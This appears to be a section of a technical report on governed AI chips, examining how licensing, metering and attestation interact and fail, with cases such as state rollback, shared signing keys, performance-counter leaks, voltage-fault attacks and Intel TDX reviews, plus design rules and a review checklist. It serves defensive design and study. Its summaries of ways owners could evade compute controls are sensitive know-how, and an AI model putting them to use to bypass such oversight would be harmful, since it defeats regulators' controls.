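So far the chip has always restored its newest save, but an owner who controls the storage might supply an older one. *Chimera* (2026) defines state continuity as the requirement that a program resume after an interruption in the same state as before, and notes that TEEs still do not guarantee it. In a voting system, for example, a machine that returns to an earlier state may vote twice. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, explain that a TEE protects a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, someone can replace the program's stored state with an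 older version undetected.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The program raises the counter at each save and includes the new value, so it can recognise an old save by its lower number. But *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that if the machine crashes after raising the counter but before finishing the save, the newest complete save also has too low a number, and the program cannot tell the crash from an attack. A governed chip that rejected such saves could lock out an honest owner, while one that accepted them could restore allowance that had already been used.

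Researchers have found ways around this. *Recalling a Witness* (2017) gives a computer-checked proof for Ariadne, a recovery protocol by Strackx and Piessens that needs only one hardware counter. Recovery from the wrong backup may fail, but it never breaks state continuity. The system in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) raises its counter twice for each change and, after a crash, ignores anything saved at the value in between, so that only completed changes count.

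According to *CRISP* (2024), the hardware counters in Intel's SGX proved impractical because of their speed and usage limits, and those in Trusted Platform Modules are also slow and short-lived. These limits push designers back towards infrequent saves. A counter alone would also not fix the hourly example, where the save with the highest number was already 54 minutes out of date.

### One key for several jobs

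In Petrie's design, a chip signs attestation reports with its private key. Petrie does not specify how a chip without secure memory would authenticate its requests for permission to run, but the same key is the obvious choice. Location checks also need a signature, so the chip might use one key for all three purposes.

Each use is reasonable by itself. The regulator treats a signed request as evidence that this chip is requesting a licence, an auditor treats a signed report as evidence of which firmware the chip runs, and the location server treats a signed challenge as evidence that the key is nearby. But if the chip signs any number a location server sends, without labelling the signature's purpose, its reply resembles the "receipt" in the shop protocol that undermined the bank's login. Depending on the message formats, a signature made for one purpose might be accepted for another.

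A false request would do limited damage, because the resulting licence would still name one chip and work only on that chip. A false firmware report would be worse, because the regulator might go on licensing a chip whose firmware no longer contained the required controls.

Domain separation, through either labels or separate keys, would close the gap. Labels would have to cover programs added by firmware updates years later, so some organisation would have to keep the list of labels and refuse to approve firmware that signs anything without a label.

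### A licence that outlasts its evidence

An attestation report describes a chip at one moment, but a licence may last for days. Petrie's example licence covers just under eight days of running time. Because it counts clock cycles and not calendar days, a chip that runs for half of each day could make it last more than 15 days. If the regulator discovers a serious flaw in the firmware the day after issuing the licence, the chip could keep using that firmware for another two weeks. The chip may also change owners or cross a border before the licence runs out. In either case, the report was true when the chip signed it, and the licence is genuine.

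*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system that would rely on such evidence to govern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. People affected by an agent would contribute to one of two funds, for or against letting it run, and a formula would give more weight to many small contributions than to a few large ones. An agent with enough net support would receive a signed licence with a metered budget of computation for one period. A separate safety ceiling would cap the budget, however popular the agent was. The licence would need renewing each period, and attested evidence about the agent's past behaviour would help people decide whether to support it.

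Chandra and colleagues restrict their system to agents whose harmful effects people can reverse. This restriction makes sense because the evidence arrives only after the agent has used the budget.

The regulator could narrow the gap by writing the oldest acceptable firmware version and an expiry date into the licence. The chip could compare both with its current state whenever it loads the licence or restarts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing expiry dates with real-time clocks, which would also discourage owners from stockpiling licences. But the chip would depend on a clock that an attacker might disturb. The firmware would also be checking its own version, so the version check helps against outdated firmware only if it still works. Shorter licences avoid that difficulty but must be renewed more often.

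### Meters that reveal too much

A meter has to measure what a chip is doing, which confidential computing is meant to hide. This conflict exposed secret keys on AMD's server processors.

AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, SEV-SNP, encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines. But the hypervisor could still read the processor's performance counters while the virtual machine ran. AMD argued that the counters could at most reveal which program was running, and that customers usually need to hide their data, not their programs.

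*CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) showed that the counters revealed data too. The hypervisor could observe 228 of the 335 types of event the researchers examined. By interrupting the virtual machine after almost every instruction and reading the counters, the researchers could follow the path a program took. Many programs take different paths depending on the data they handle, so the path can reveal that data.

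Gast and colleagues used the counts from a single signature to recover a complete 4,096-bit RSA private key in less than eight minutes, and they succeeded with all ten keys they tried. They also attacked a program that checks six-digit one-time passwords. The program compares the digits in order and stops at the first wrong one, so the counts show how many digits were right, and an attacker can work out one digit at a time. The attack took 31 guesses on average, compared with up to a million for blind guessing, and succeeded before the password expired in all 50 trials.

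The counters had counted correctly and the encryption had kept the memory unreadable, but the design did not limit how often or how precisely the host could read the counters. AMD had told customers that it would not protect them from every side channel and had advised them to use code whose behaviour does not depend on secrets. Gast and colleagues reply that this is impractical for a whole virtual machine, which contains an operating system and many programs that were not written with such an attacker in mind.

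*TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMD's remedy was to disable the counters. Intel hides them in a similar way, though some of its counters cover a whole processor core and still leaked a private key in later tests. Hiding counters also has a drawback, because cloud companies use them for billing, balancing work between machines and detecting customers who mine cryptocurrency against the rules, as Gast and colleagues point out. Disabling the counters on a governed AI chip might also stop the meter from working.

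Weissteiner and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the totals useful. The processor would collect the counts inside the TEE, release them only after, say, a million instructions, and add noise of at most 1,024 to each reading. They calculate that attacks that took between 0.58 and 429 seconds would take between 1 and 775.6 days, and they estimate a slowdown of less than 0.09 per cent. No manufacturer has built this yet. The noise would hardly matter for licensing, because an error of 1,024 in an allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles is about one part in a trillion.

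These attacks were on server processors and do not show that an AI chip's meter would reveal a customer's model. However, O'Gara and colleagues expect the risk of leaks to grow as a monitor has access to more of a chip's activity. Petrie and Aarne also note that, on existing hardware, a guarantee processor on a separate card might need to read the AI chip's memory, but Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocks such access. Nvidia might have to change that mode.

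A specification for a governed chip would therefore need to state who may read each count, how often and at what precision. If the regulator only needs to know how much of a licence a chip has used, one total reported at renewal may be enough.

### Power management and isolation

Processors save electricity by adjusting their voltage and clock frequency to their workload. *CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) used these controls to break into TrustZone, the TEE in many phones with ARM processors.

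A digital circuit passes its results along at each tick of the clock, so it needs enough time between ticks:

time between ticks ≥ time for a signal to cross the circuit + time to store it.

A higher frequency reduces the left side, and a lower voltage slows the signals, which increases the right side. If the condition fails, the circuit may store a wrong bit. On the Nexus 6 phone that Tang and colleagues tested, ordinary system software could set the frequency and voltage beyond the manufacturer's recommended limits. These settings still applied when the same processor core ran protected code.

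The researchers controlled the phone's operating system but had no physical access to the phone. They caused errors that let them extract a secret key from TrustZone. In a second attack, they made TrustZone accept a program they had signed themselves. That required a particular error, which occurred about once in 65 attempts.

TrustZone kept outside software away from its memory as intended, and the power controls responded to the software in charge of them. But TrustZone's guarantee depended on the processor calculating correctly, and an outsider could use the power controls to make it miscalculate. Tang and colleagues conclude that the failure came from a series of sensible engineering decisions made without considering security, rather than from a specific bug.

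A chip that checks a licence's signature makes the same assumption. A sealed enclosure might not help, because commands to change the power settings would arrive through the chip's normal controls. The specification would need to forbid any setting at which the security circuits might not work reliably, and the hardware would have to enforce this.

Tang and colleagues explain why such a limit is hard to set. Engineers learn the safe range only by testing finished chips, that range varies even between chips of the same design, and manufacturers use the same voltage-control part in many products. Giving protected code its own power controls would avoid some of these problems but cost more. The researchers doubt any single fix would be enough.

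Power management could also make an untampered chip fail Petrie's check that several meters agree, and so lose the rest of its licence. Suppose one meter counts clock cycles and another measures energy. When a data centre lowers the voltage to save electricity, the chip uses less energy per cycle, and a check designed for the normal voltage might flag the difference as tampering. The check's designers would have to allow for every approved power setting.

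### When revocation stops an honest fleet

If an attacker extracts a key that lets anyone forge attestation reports, as Chuang and colleagues did with Intel's processors, the manufacturer should revoke it. Verifiers will then reject all reports that depend on the key, including those from machines that nobody has tampered with. If the regulator renews licences only for chips that can attest, those machines will also run out of allowance.

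If a company has 10,000 genuine chips on eight-day licences, with renewal dates spread evenly, it loses about 1,250 chips a day after the revocation, and all of them have stopped after eight days. The manufacturer was right to revoke the key, the regulator followed its own rule, and each chip halted as it should, but nobody had decided what should happen to owners who cannot attest through no fault of their own.

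If each chip has its own key, as in Petrie's design, the manufacturer can revoke one key without affecting the other chips. This does not help if the problem is in something the chips share, such as the manufacturer's certificate or a flawed firmware version. In that case, the regulator could issue short emergency licences to owners who pass a physical inspection. It would have to keep these exceptions narrow, or an attacker could leak a key on purpose to avoid attestation for a while.

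Licensing can also block repairs. If a chip needs a licence to install new firmware, and new firmware to get a licence, it will never run again. The update function should therefore work without a licence but still check the manufacturer's signature.

### Nine states or twenty-seven

Separate reviews would probably miss most of these failures. Suppose that each layer can be in one of three states.

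| Layer | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Allowance remains | Waiting for renewal | No allowance |
| Metering | Saved count is current | Saved count is out of date | Restoring after a crash |
| Attestation | Report is recent | Report is old | Key revoked |

With three states per layer, three teams that each review one layer have 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 states to consider in total. The whole chip can combine any one state from each layer, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A fourth layer with three states would raise the 9 to 12 and the 27 to 81. In general, n layers with k states each have nk states to review separately but kⁿ combinations to review together.

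In the recovery example, the chip has allowance, is restoring its count after a crash and has a recent report. The teams would find nothing wrong with any of these states individually. Listing all 27 combinations of states would not reveal the fault either, because it occurs in a step from one combination to another, when the allowance rises from 610 to 700. There are 27 × 26 = 702 possible steps between different combinations, though many could not occur on a real chip. The SPDM attack also depended on sequence, because the attacker began in one mode and finished in another.

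Such faults are easier to overlook when different groups review each mechanism. A regulator might review the licences, while the manufacturer's security team reviews the attestation and its circuit designers review the meter. None of them would be responsible for checking that a restart does not increase the allowance. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in research on AI security, which often examines software and hardware separately although attackers can combine weaknesses in both.

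O'Gara and colleagues warn that securing each component in isolation is not enough, because the components exchange data. They cite Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors, as examples of leaks between layers of a design. They recommend examining combinations of subsystems through exhaustive testing or formal proof.

### Do more layers make up for this?

Supporters of layering could reply that no layer has to be perfect. This is the idea of defence in depth, and O'Gara and colleagues recommend it because an attacker is less likely to get past several defences than one. Suppose that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of defeating each of three layers, and that the three chances are independent. The chance of defeating them all is

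0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now add a 0.1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure that defeats all three layers at once. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The shared weakness has made complete failure a thousand times more likely. Making every layer ten times stronger would hardly change the result, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

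These probabilities are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. But the proposed designs have plausible common causes of failure. One is the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, because whoever holds it could change the licence check, the meter and the contents of attestation reports together. Ansari identifies the guarantee processor as another, because it is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits but becomes a single point of failure.

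The calculation is also too kind to this particular combination, because it assumes that an attacker must defeat every layer. Licensing, attestation and metering do different jobs, and licensing relies on the other two. If the meter reports too little, a perfect licence check will enforce the wrong limit. Where a failure in any one layer is enough to break the whole, the chance of failure is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03,

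or about 3 per cent, three times the figure for a single layer. Defence in depth works better for layers that protect the same thing, such as several tamper sensors in one enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest letting such sensors check and trigger one another, so that attackers cannot study them separately. Reviewers would face the same difficulty.

More layers also create more ways for an honest chip to stop. If licensing, attestation and metering each work 99.9 per cent of the time, and the chip needs all three, then it is available for

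0.999³ ≈ 99.7 per cent

of the time. If the outages are independent, that means about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with just under 9 for one layer.

False alarms add up across a data centre. If each of 10,000 chips wrongly detected tampering once in ten years, the operator would have 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. A single false alarm could interrupt a training run that depends on thousands of other chips, and a chip designed to destroy itself when it detects tampering would be permanently lost.

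Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on any decision that at least two of them agree on. If each worked 99.9 per cent of the time and failed independently, at least two would be working for all but about a minute and a half a year. But this method requires three devices that perform the same check. Licensing and metering perform different checks, so neither can make up for a failure in the other. Petrie and Aarne also caution that each additional processor is another that somebody might compromise to sabotage the chip.

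## How can combined mechanisms be designed and checked?

Engineers repaired TLS, SPDM and email only after researchers broke them. Most of the repairs follow one of five rules, which designers can also apply in advance. The rules address the four common sources of interaction failure: shared keys, missing binding, inconsistent interpretation, and shared state or hardware.

### Five design rules

Each purpose should have its own key, or at least its own label if two purposes must share a key, to prevent attacks through shared keys. A label also shows the recipient how to read a message, which prevents many inconsistent interpretations. Guttman worked out how separate two protocols need to be, using the example of a Trusted Platform Module that obtains a certificate for a new signing key. The certificate authority encrypts the certificate so that only the right module can open it. Other protocols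 may use the certificate later, as long as they never create messages in the formats reserved for issuing it and never release a certificate from its encryption. Similarly, licensing software on an AI chip could read attestation reports without endangering attestation, as long as it could not produce them. Licensing would still suffer if attestation went wrong.

Designers should also bind each step to the full transcript, so that nobody can combine evidence from different devices or sessions. A chip's request for a new licence could take this form:

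request = Sign("licence request", chip, nonce, H(report), units used, last licence)

Here H(report) is a hash of the chip's latest attestation report. The label prevents the signature from passing as an attestation. The other items tie the firmware, the meter reading and the licence history to one chip at one point in time. The regulator would put a hash of the request in the new licence. But a transcript helps only if it covers everything the two sides act on. In the Opossum attack, the transcript omitted the unencrypted messages, and in the SPDM attack, both sides omitted the same key exchange from theirs.

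A system with several modes needs an explicit joint state machine, a single description of which messages it accepts at each point. Without one, a program can accept message sequences that its designers did not consider, as *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) shows. Suppose one mode of a protocol expects message A and then B, while another expects C and then D. If a programmer reuses code between the modes, the program may accept A or C, followed by B or D, which adds the sequences A, D and C, B. If C carries the server's signature, the sequence A, D may skip the check of the server's identity.

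The TLS standard listed a message sequence for each mode and left programmers to combine them. Beurdouche and colleagues tested TLS libraries with sequences that skipped a message, repeated one or jumped to another mode, and found serious flaws in six of the eight they examined. Java's library let a server skip almost every message, so an attacker could impersonate any website to a Java program. The libraries accepted sequences that the standard did not allow, so these were coding bugs, but they would have been easier to avoid if the standard had included a single state machine covering all the modes.

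Beurdouche and colleagues then wrote a state machine of about 500 lines for OpenSSL and used a verification tool to prove that it accepted only the permitted sequences. The proof assumed that the rest of OpenSSL would not interfere with this code, and it did not cover the cryptography.

Every piece of shared state needs a single owner that makes all changes to it and enforces the rules for them. Intel's TDX, which supports confidential virtual machines, had no such owner for a machine's settings during live migration, when a running machine is moved to another server. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) found that only the migration functions tracked an unfinished import, so the function that builds new machines could change settings the import had already checked. A dishonest host could use this to enable debugging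 on a protected machine and read its memory. Intel added an "import started" state that blocks the build function.

On a governed chip, the remaining allowance would need an owner of this kind. The recovery function could send that component a saved value to restore, but the component would reject any value that raised the allowance without a new licence.

Finally, manufacturers should remove modes that nobody needs. Browsers had stopped offering export-grade encryption years before 2015, but many TLS libraries still contained the code. In the FREAK attack, which Beurdouche and colleagues discovered, an attacker obtained a server's weak 512-bit export key and passed it to a client that had asked for ordinary encryption, and the client accepted it because of a state machine flaw. More than a quarter of HTTPS servers still supported the export mode, and the researchers broke such keys within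 hours on rented computers. Removing a mode eliminates all its interactions, though owners of old equipment may lose access.

### A review checklist for a governed chip

Since no known chip has all three layers, this checklist draws on published designs and failures in comparable systems. Reviewers should answer its questions for the whole chip.

1. **Keys:** What does each key sign or decrypt? Does every signature carry a label for its purpose, and who approves new labels?
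2. **Binding:** Do the attestation report, meter reading and licence request demonstrably come from the same chip and the same period?
3. **Meaning:** Do all the layers use the same unit of computation and read chip identifiers and version numbers in the same way?
4. **Sequence:** Which messages does the chip accept in each combined state, including during a crash, an update or the expiry of a licence? Does it reject all others?
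5. **Ownership:** Which component may change the allowance, the highest licence number and the minimum firmware version? Can a restart or a restored backup undo a change?
6. **Unused modes:** Has the manufacturer removed debugging access, old licence formats and any way to start the chip without a licence?
7. **Side effects:** Who can read the meter, and how precisely? Can power management disturb the security circuits?
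8. **Common causes:** Which layers fail together if someone steals a signing key or stops the clock?
9. **Recovery:** Can an honest owner install a repair after the licence has expired or the manufacturer has revoked a key?
10. **Updates:** Which of these answers might a firmware update change, and who must check them again?

Question 5 would reveal the problem with the hourly save, which restored a crashed chip's allowance, and question 9 would reveal the deadlock between licences and firmware updates.

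### Modelling the whole system

A checklist finds only the problems that someone anticipated. Symbolic tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif treat messages as abstract terms. They can find other problems because they search through the possible orders of messages and everything an attacker could build from those messages. Researchers found the SPDM attack this way.

The method scales badly. *AutoTam* (2026) explains that no program can settle every case when participants can create new values such as nonces. The tools therefore depend on rules of thumb or search only a limited number of sessions. A large protocol may also take experts months to analyse, as SPDM did. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) notes that users may have to simplify their models, which can make the models less faithful to the real protocol.

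Groß and Mödersheim also note that protocols can combine in many ways, even infinitely many if they can be stacked on themselves, and that no tool can check each combination separately. They add that if engineers slightly change one protocol, they have to verify the entire combination again. For a governed chip, a small change to the licence format could require engineers to redo the proofs about attestation and metering.

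### Proving the parts separately

Composition theorems let analysts prove protocols secure one at a time if the protocols are disjoint, meaning that neither can accept the other's messages as its own. To see why, suppose an attacker breaks a property of one protocol while both are running. The analyst can remove the other protocol's steps and replace its messages with random values. The attack still works because the first protocol could not interpret those messages, so a separate analysis of the first protocol should have found it.

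Groß and Mödersheim extended this approach to stacks of any height, including TLS inside TLS. Their conditions require each message to differ in form from an encrypted copy of itself. Their deliberately poor protocol lacked this distinction. An engineer can check these conditions by inspecting the message formats. TLS satisfied them, as did IPsec, a protocol for private network links. Kerberos, a widely used login system, did not, because its server creates session keys without a contribution from the user.

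These theorems were little help with modern protocols, which are designed to limit the damage when a key leaks. Forward secrecy, for example, means that stealing a long-term key does not expose earlier sessions. A model can test this only if it lets the attacker learn a key partway through a run. Earlier theorems did not allow this for data that the protocols share, but the 2026 theorem by Cremers and colleagues in *Secure Protocol Composition under Dynamic Corruption* does.

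Suppose that protocol Q creates keys and passes them to protocol P, which uses them to send data. Write P[Q] for the combination, and let α be a property of either protocol. In simplified form, the theorem states

P ⊨ α and Q ⊨ α ⟹ P[Q] ⊨ α,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". When analysing P alone, the analyst replaces Q with a stand-in that simply gives both sides the same key. There are five conditions:

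- P and Q use different cryptographic functions. One function with two fixed labels counts as two functions if the labels always give different outputs.
- The protocols set up all shared values properly, and both analyses allow the same shared secrets to leak.
- Neither protocol uses a shared value as the name of a communication channel.
- Neither protocol reveals a shared value by itself.
- Shared values stay distinct from all others, so the protocols do not keep extra copies of them.

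Cremers and colleagues applied the theorem to TLS 1.3 with Encrypted Client Hello, an extension that hides which website a client is contacting. They wanted to prove forward secrecy for the master secret. They treated the key exchange as Q, and authentication and data transfer as P. Because the property concerns only the key exchange, the tool could analyze it without the rest of the protocol once they had checked the theorem's conditions.

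They compared the two methods in 32 scenarios, with a 48-hour limit per run. All 32 compositional analyses finished, but four of the whole-protocol analyses (12.5 per cent, which their abstract gives as 10 per cent) did not. In the 28 scenarios where both finished, the compositional method took 71 per cent less time and used 86 per cent less memory on average. The longest completed whole-protocol run took 29 hours and 43 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 31 minutes for the compositional run.

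The compositional analysis saved almost no time in four scenarios, and was slightly slower in one of them. These four scenarios involved little activity after the handshake, so the analysis had little to leave out. The savings therefore depend on where an analyst can divide the protocol. The experiment tested only one property, so it does not show that every security proof for TLS would become easier.

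The theorem covers trace properties, which concern what can happen in a single run. It leaves out many privacy properties, which require two runs to look the same to an attacker. Some deployed protocols do not meet the disjointness condition, though adding labels can often fix this. The method makes proofs easier but does not help find attacks.

Data must pass in only one direction, which is awkward for a governed chip because a licence gives the meter a limit and the meter's total then goes back to the licensing system for the next renewal. Another result in the paper might help. Under similar conditions, if a protocol calls itself repeatedly with a different label each time, a proof for one round covers any number of rounds. A designer could try treating each licence period as a round, with the licence number as its label, so that the total from one period passes forward to the next. The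 designer would still have to show that the meter and the licence check meet the other conditions.

### Which assumptions does a new layer add?

A successful proof shows that its assumptions are sufficient, but some may be unnecessary. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest sets of assumptions that a protocol needs. For every attack on a goal, the method lists the assumptions that would stop it. A set of assumptions is sufficient if it contains at least one assumption from every list.

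Suppose Bob sends Alice a nonce and she signs it together with both their names. An attacker who has Alice's key can forge her answer, and one who has seen her answer to the same nonce can replay it. Bob must therefore assume that Alice's key is secret and that his nonce is new. He does not have to assume that his own key is secret, because having it would not help an attacker forge or replay Alice's answer.

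The same method can reveal an interaction failure. If every attack on the separate protocols still works on the combination, the combination needs at least the assumptions of its parts. If it needs more, the protocols have interfered with each other. Mittal and Thakkar examined three pairs. Two needed no extra assumptions, but the third did, because one protocol's messages could be mistaken for the other's. They conjecture that disjoint encryption always prevents this, but have not proved it.

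Designers of a governed chip could ask whether adding a location check makes licensing depend on any new assumptions. The answer would be only as reliable as the verifier that searches for attacks, and finding the smallest set of assumptions can take a very long time when there are many candidates.

### What proofs leave out

A protocol proof does not cover physical effects that its model omits. A Tamarin model of the attestation protocol, for example, would not normally include the processor's cache or the voltage controls used to break TrustZone. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) discusses research in which a malicious cloud host inferred data from confidential virtual machines by observing shared processor resources such as the cache. Intel says software can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels.

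A verified design can also have a faulty implementation. *AutoTam* generates Tamarin models from protocol implementations to narrow the gap between the two. But a model of the protocol code would still leave out the processor that runs it.

Models usually omit day-to-day operations as well. In the ALPACA attack, a wildcard certificate let attackers redirect web traffic to a file server, and one forgotten mail server could expose a website to DROWN. For a governed chip, the equivalent might be a test key that the factory never deleted, or an employee who approves emergency licences without checking the inspection record.

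Updates can make a proof obsolete. Swidowski and colleagues report that version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the TDX module, including 8,034 that define settings and tables. Kodalapura, an Intel security researcher, lists support for devices such as GPUs and AI accelerators in confidential virtual machines as another major addition, made in version 2.0. A proof about version 1.0 would not cover how these features interact.

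### Joint red-teaming

In red-teaming, people try to break a system with its owner's permission. To find interaction failures, the team needs access to the whole system and to the engineers responsible for each part. Intel has opened TDX to several reviews of this kind.

Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud reported ten vulnerabilities in version 1.0. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, then examined 29 possible lines of attack on version 1.5 and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Their four-month review ended with two weeks of in-person work. Microsoft also built an emulator that could check certain security properties while the code ran.

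One of the vulnerabilities came from circular trust between migration and attestation. A helper virtual machine handles the migration keys, and a customer can trust the helper because the migrating machine's attestation data identifies it. But during migration, protecting that data depended on the helper. A malicious helper could therefore let someone alter the data to make a malicious machine look genuine. Intel fixed this by preventing migration from changing the field that identifies the helper. Intel also disabled a feature for reattaching helpers after the reviewers found that it could attach a malicious helper to a machine that had already passed attestation.

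Swidowski and colleagues found five more vulnerabilities in 2025, including the unfinished import. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced further TDX flaws, some of which could let a host bypass attestation checks. The reviews covered different features, so the number of flaws in each does not show whether TDX became safer. But flaws repeatedly remained after expert reviews done with Intel's help.

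A red team for a governed chip should have goals that concern the whole system. It might try to obtain more computation than the licences allow, renew a licence with another chip's report, or shut down an honest owner's data centre.

### Open hardware

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a chip that its other security checks depend on, such as the circuits that verify firmware at start-up. If the design is open, outsiders can look for hidden controls and build models from the actual design instead of a summary. This would matter most under an international agreement, where one country might not trust another's manufacturer.

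Closed designs are hard to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's confidential computing system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect, so the researchers first had to reconstruct how it worked. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to be open source and auditable. They note that spreading its parts throughout an AI chip would make them harder to disable but also harder to audit. They suggest giving it dedicated blocks that the manufacturer could open to auditors while keeping the rest of the chip secret.

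Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will find its flaws. According to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, the version of the TDX module that Google reviewed was already public. Auditors would also need evidence that the factory built the published design. Petrie and Aarne list a separate requirement, that third parties have a way to verify the system.

### AI systems as reviewers

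AI could reduce the expert labour that whole-system analysis requires. In the 2025 TDX review, Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to search 97 functions for speculative-execution leaks, which occur when a processor starts work before a security check has finished. The search took about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports. The researchers spent three days removing duplicates and false alarms, which left 16 possible leaks. Intel had already fixed nine, two would matter only on different hardware, and five were new.

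Gemini sometimes misidentified which parts of the system to trust, and it could not process all the code and specifications at once. These limits applied to models available in 2025, and later models are much more capable. The leaks Gemini found were weaknesses in how individual functions ran on the processor, not conflicts between two security mechanisms.

*MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automated a task closer to composition analysis, turning a written description of a protocol into a complete Tamarin model. One AI agent writes the protocol's rules and another writes the security properties. A third reads Tamarin's results and decides which of the others should work next, but does no modelling itself. The researchers tested the system on 10 protocols and 139 altered versions, some with deliberately introduced vulnerabilities. It had the best average scores, ahead of the coding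 agents Codex and Claude Code, although it used a weaker language model. When the researchers removed the third agent, the scores for properties and verification fell to zero.

A model can pass every security test only because the protocol never runs, so Xiao and colleagues gave lower scores to proofs with fewer steps than the expert version. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* automates a later stage by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to guide Tamarin's proofs.

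In these three projects, AI found hardware leaks, wrote models and helped with proofs. None of them reports an AI system discovering an interaction failure in a deployed protocol, but these tasks make up much of the work of finding one. If automated modelling took little effort, engineers could recheck the whole system after every update, though people would still have to make sure that the model matched the chip.

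### Fewer mechanisms or more layers?

One reason to use fewer mechanisms is that each new one adds keys, states and code that can interfere with the others. A small design is also easier to model as a whole. The unfinished import affected only virtual machines whose owners allowed migration, and Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to check that migration was off until they had the fix.

Disabling a feature does not always remove its security risk. Hania and colleagues found that an attacker could use the migration code in the TDX module to imitate a machine whose owner had forbidden migration. The code's presence created the risk, whatever the owner had chosen. This is a strong argument for removing unnecessary functions from a governed chip instead of adding a setting that disables them.

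Supporters of layering can point out that proofs don't cover every way a system can fail. A minimal chip with a perfect licensing protocol might still fail when someone disturbs its voltage. Swidowski and colleagues concluded from their findings that confidential computing needs additional security controls, in line with defence in depth.

The two positions are compatible if the extra layers share no keys, clock or firmware with the mechanisms on the chip. Physical inspections are a good example. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre even if an attacker has stolen the manufacturer's signing key, and the inspection adds no code to the chip.

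The right number of mechanisms also depends on the goal. Location checks and inspections could help find smuggled chips without an on-chip meter. Enforcing a limit on training computation requires some form of measurement, so a meter may be worth its added risks. In that case, designers could keep the on-chip mechanisms few enough to analyse together and compare the meter's totals with cloud companies' billing records.
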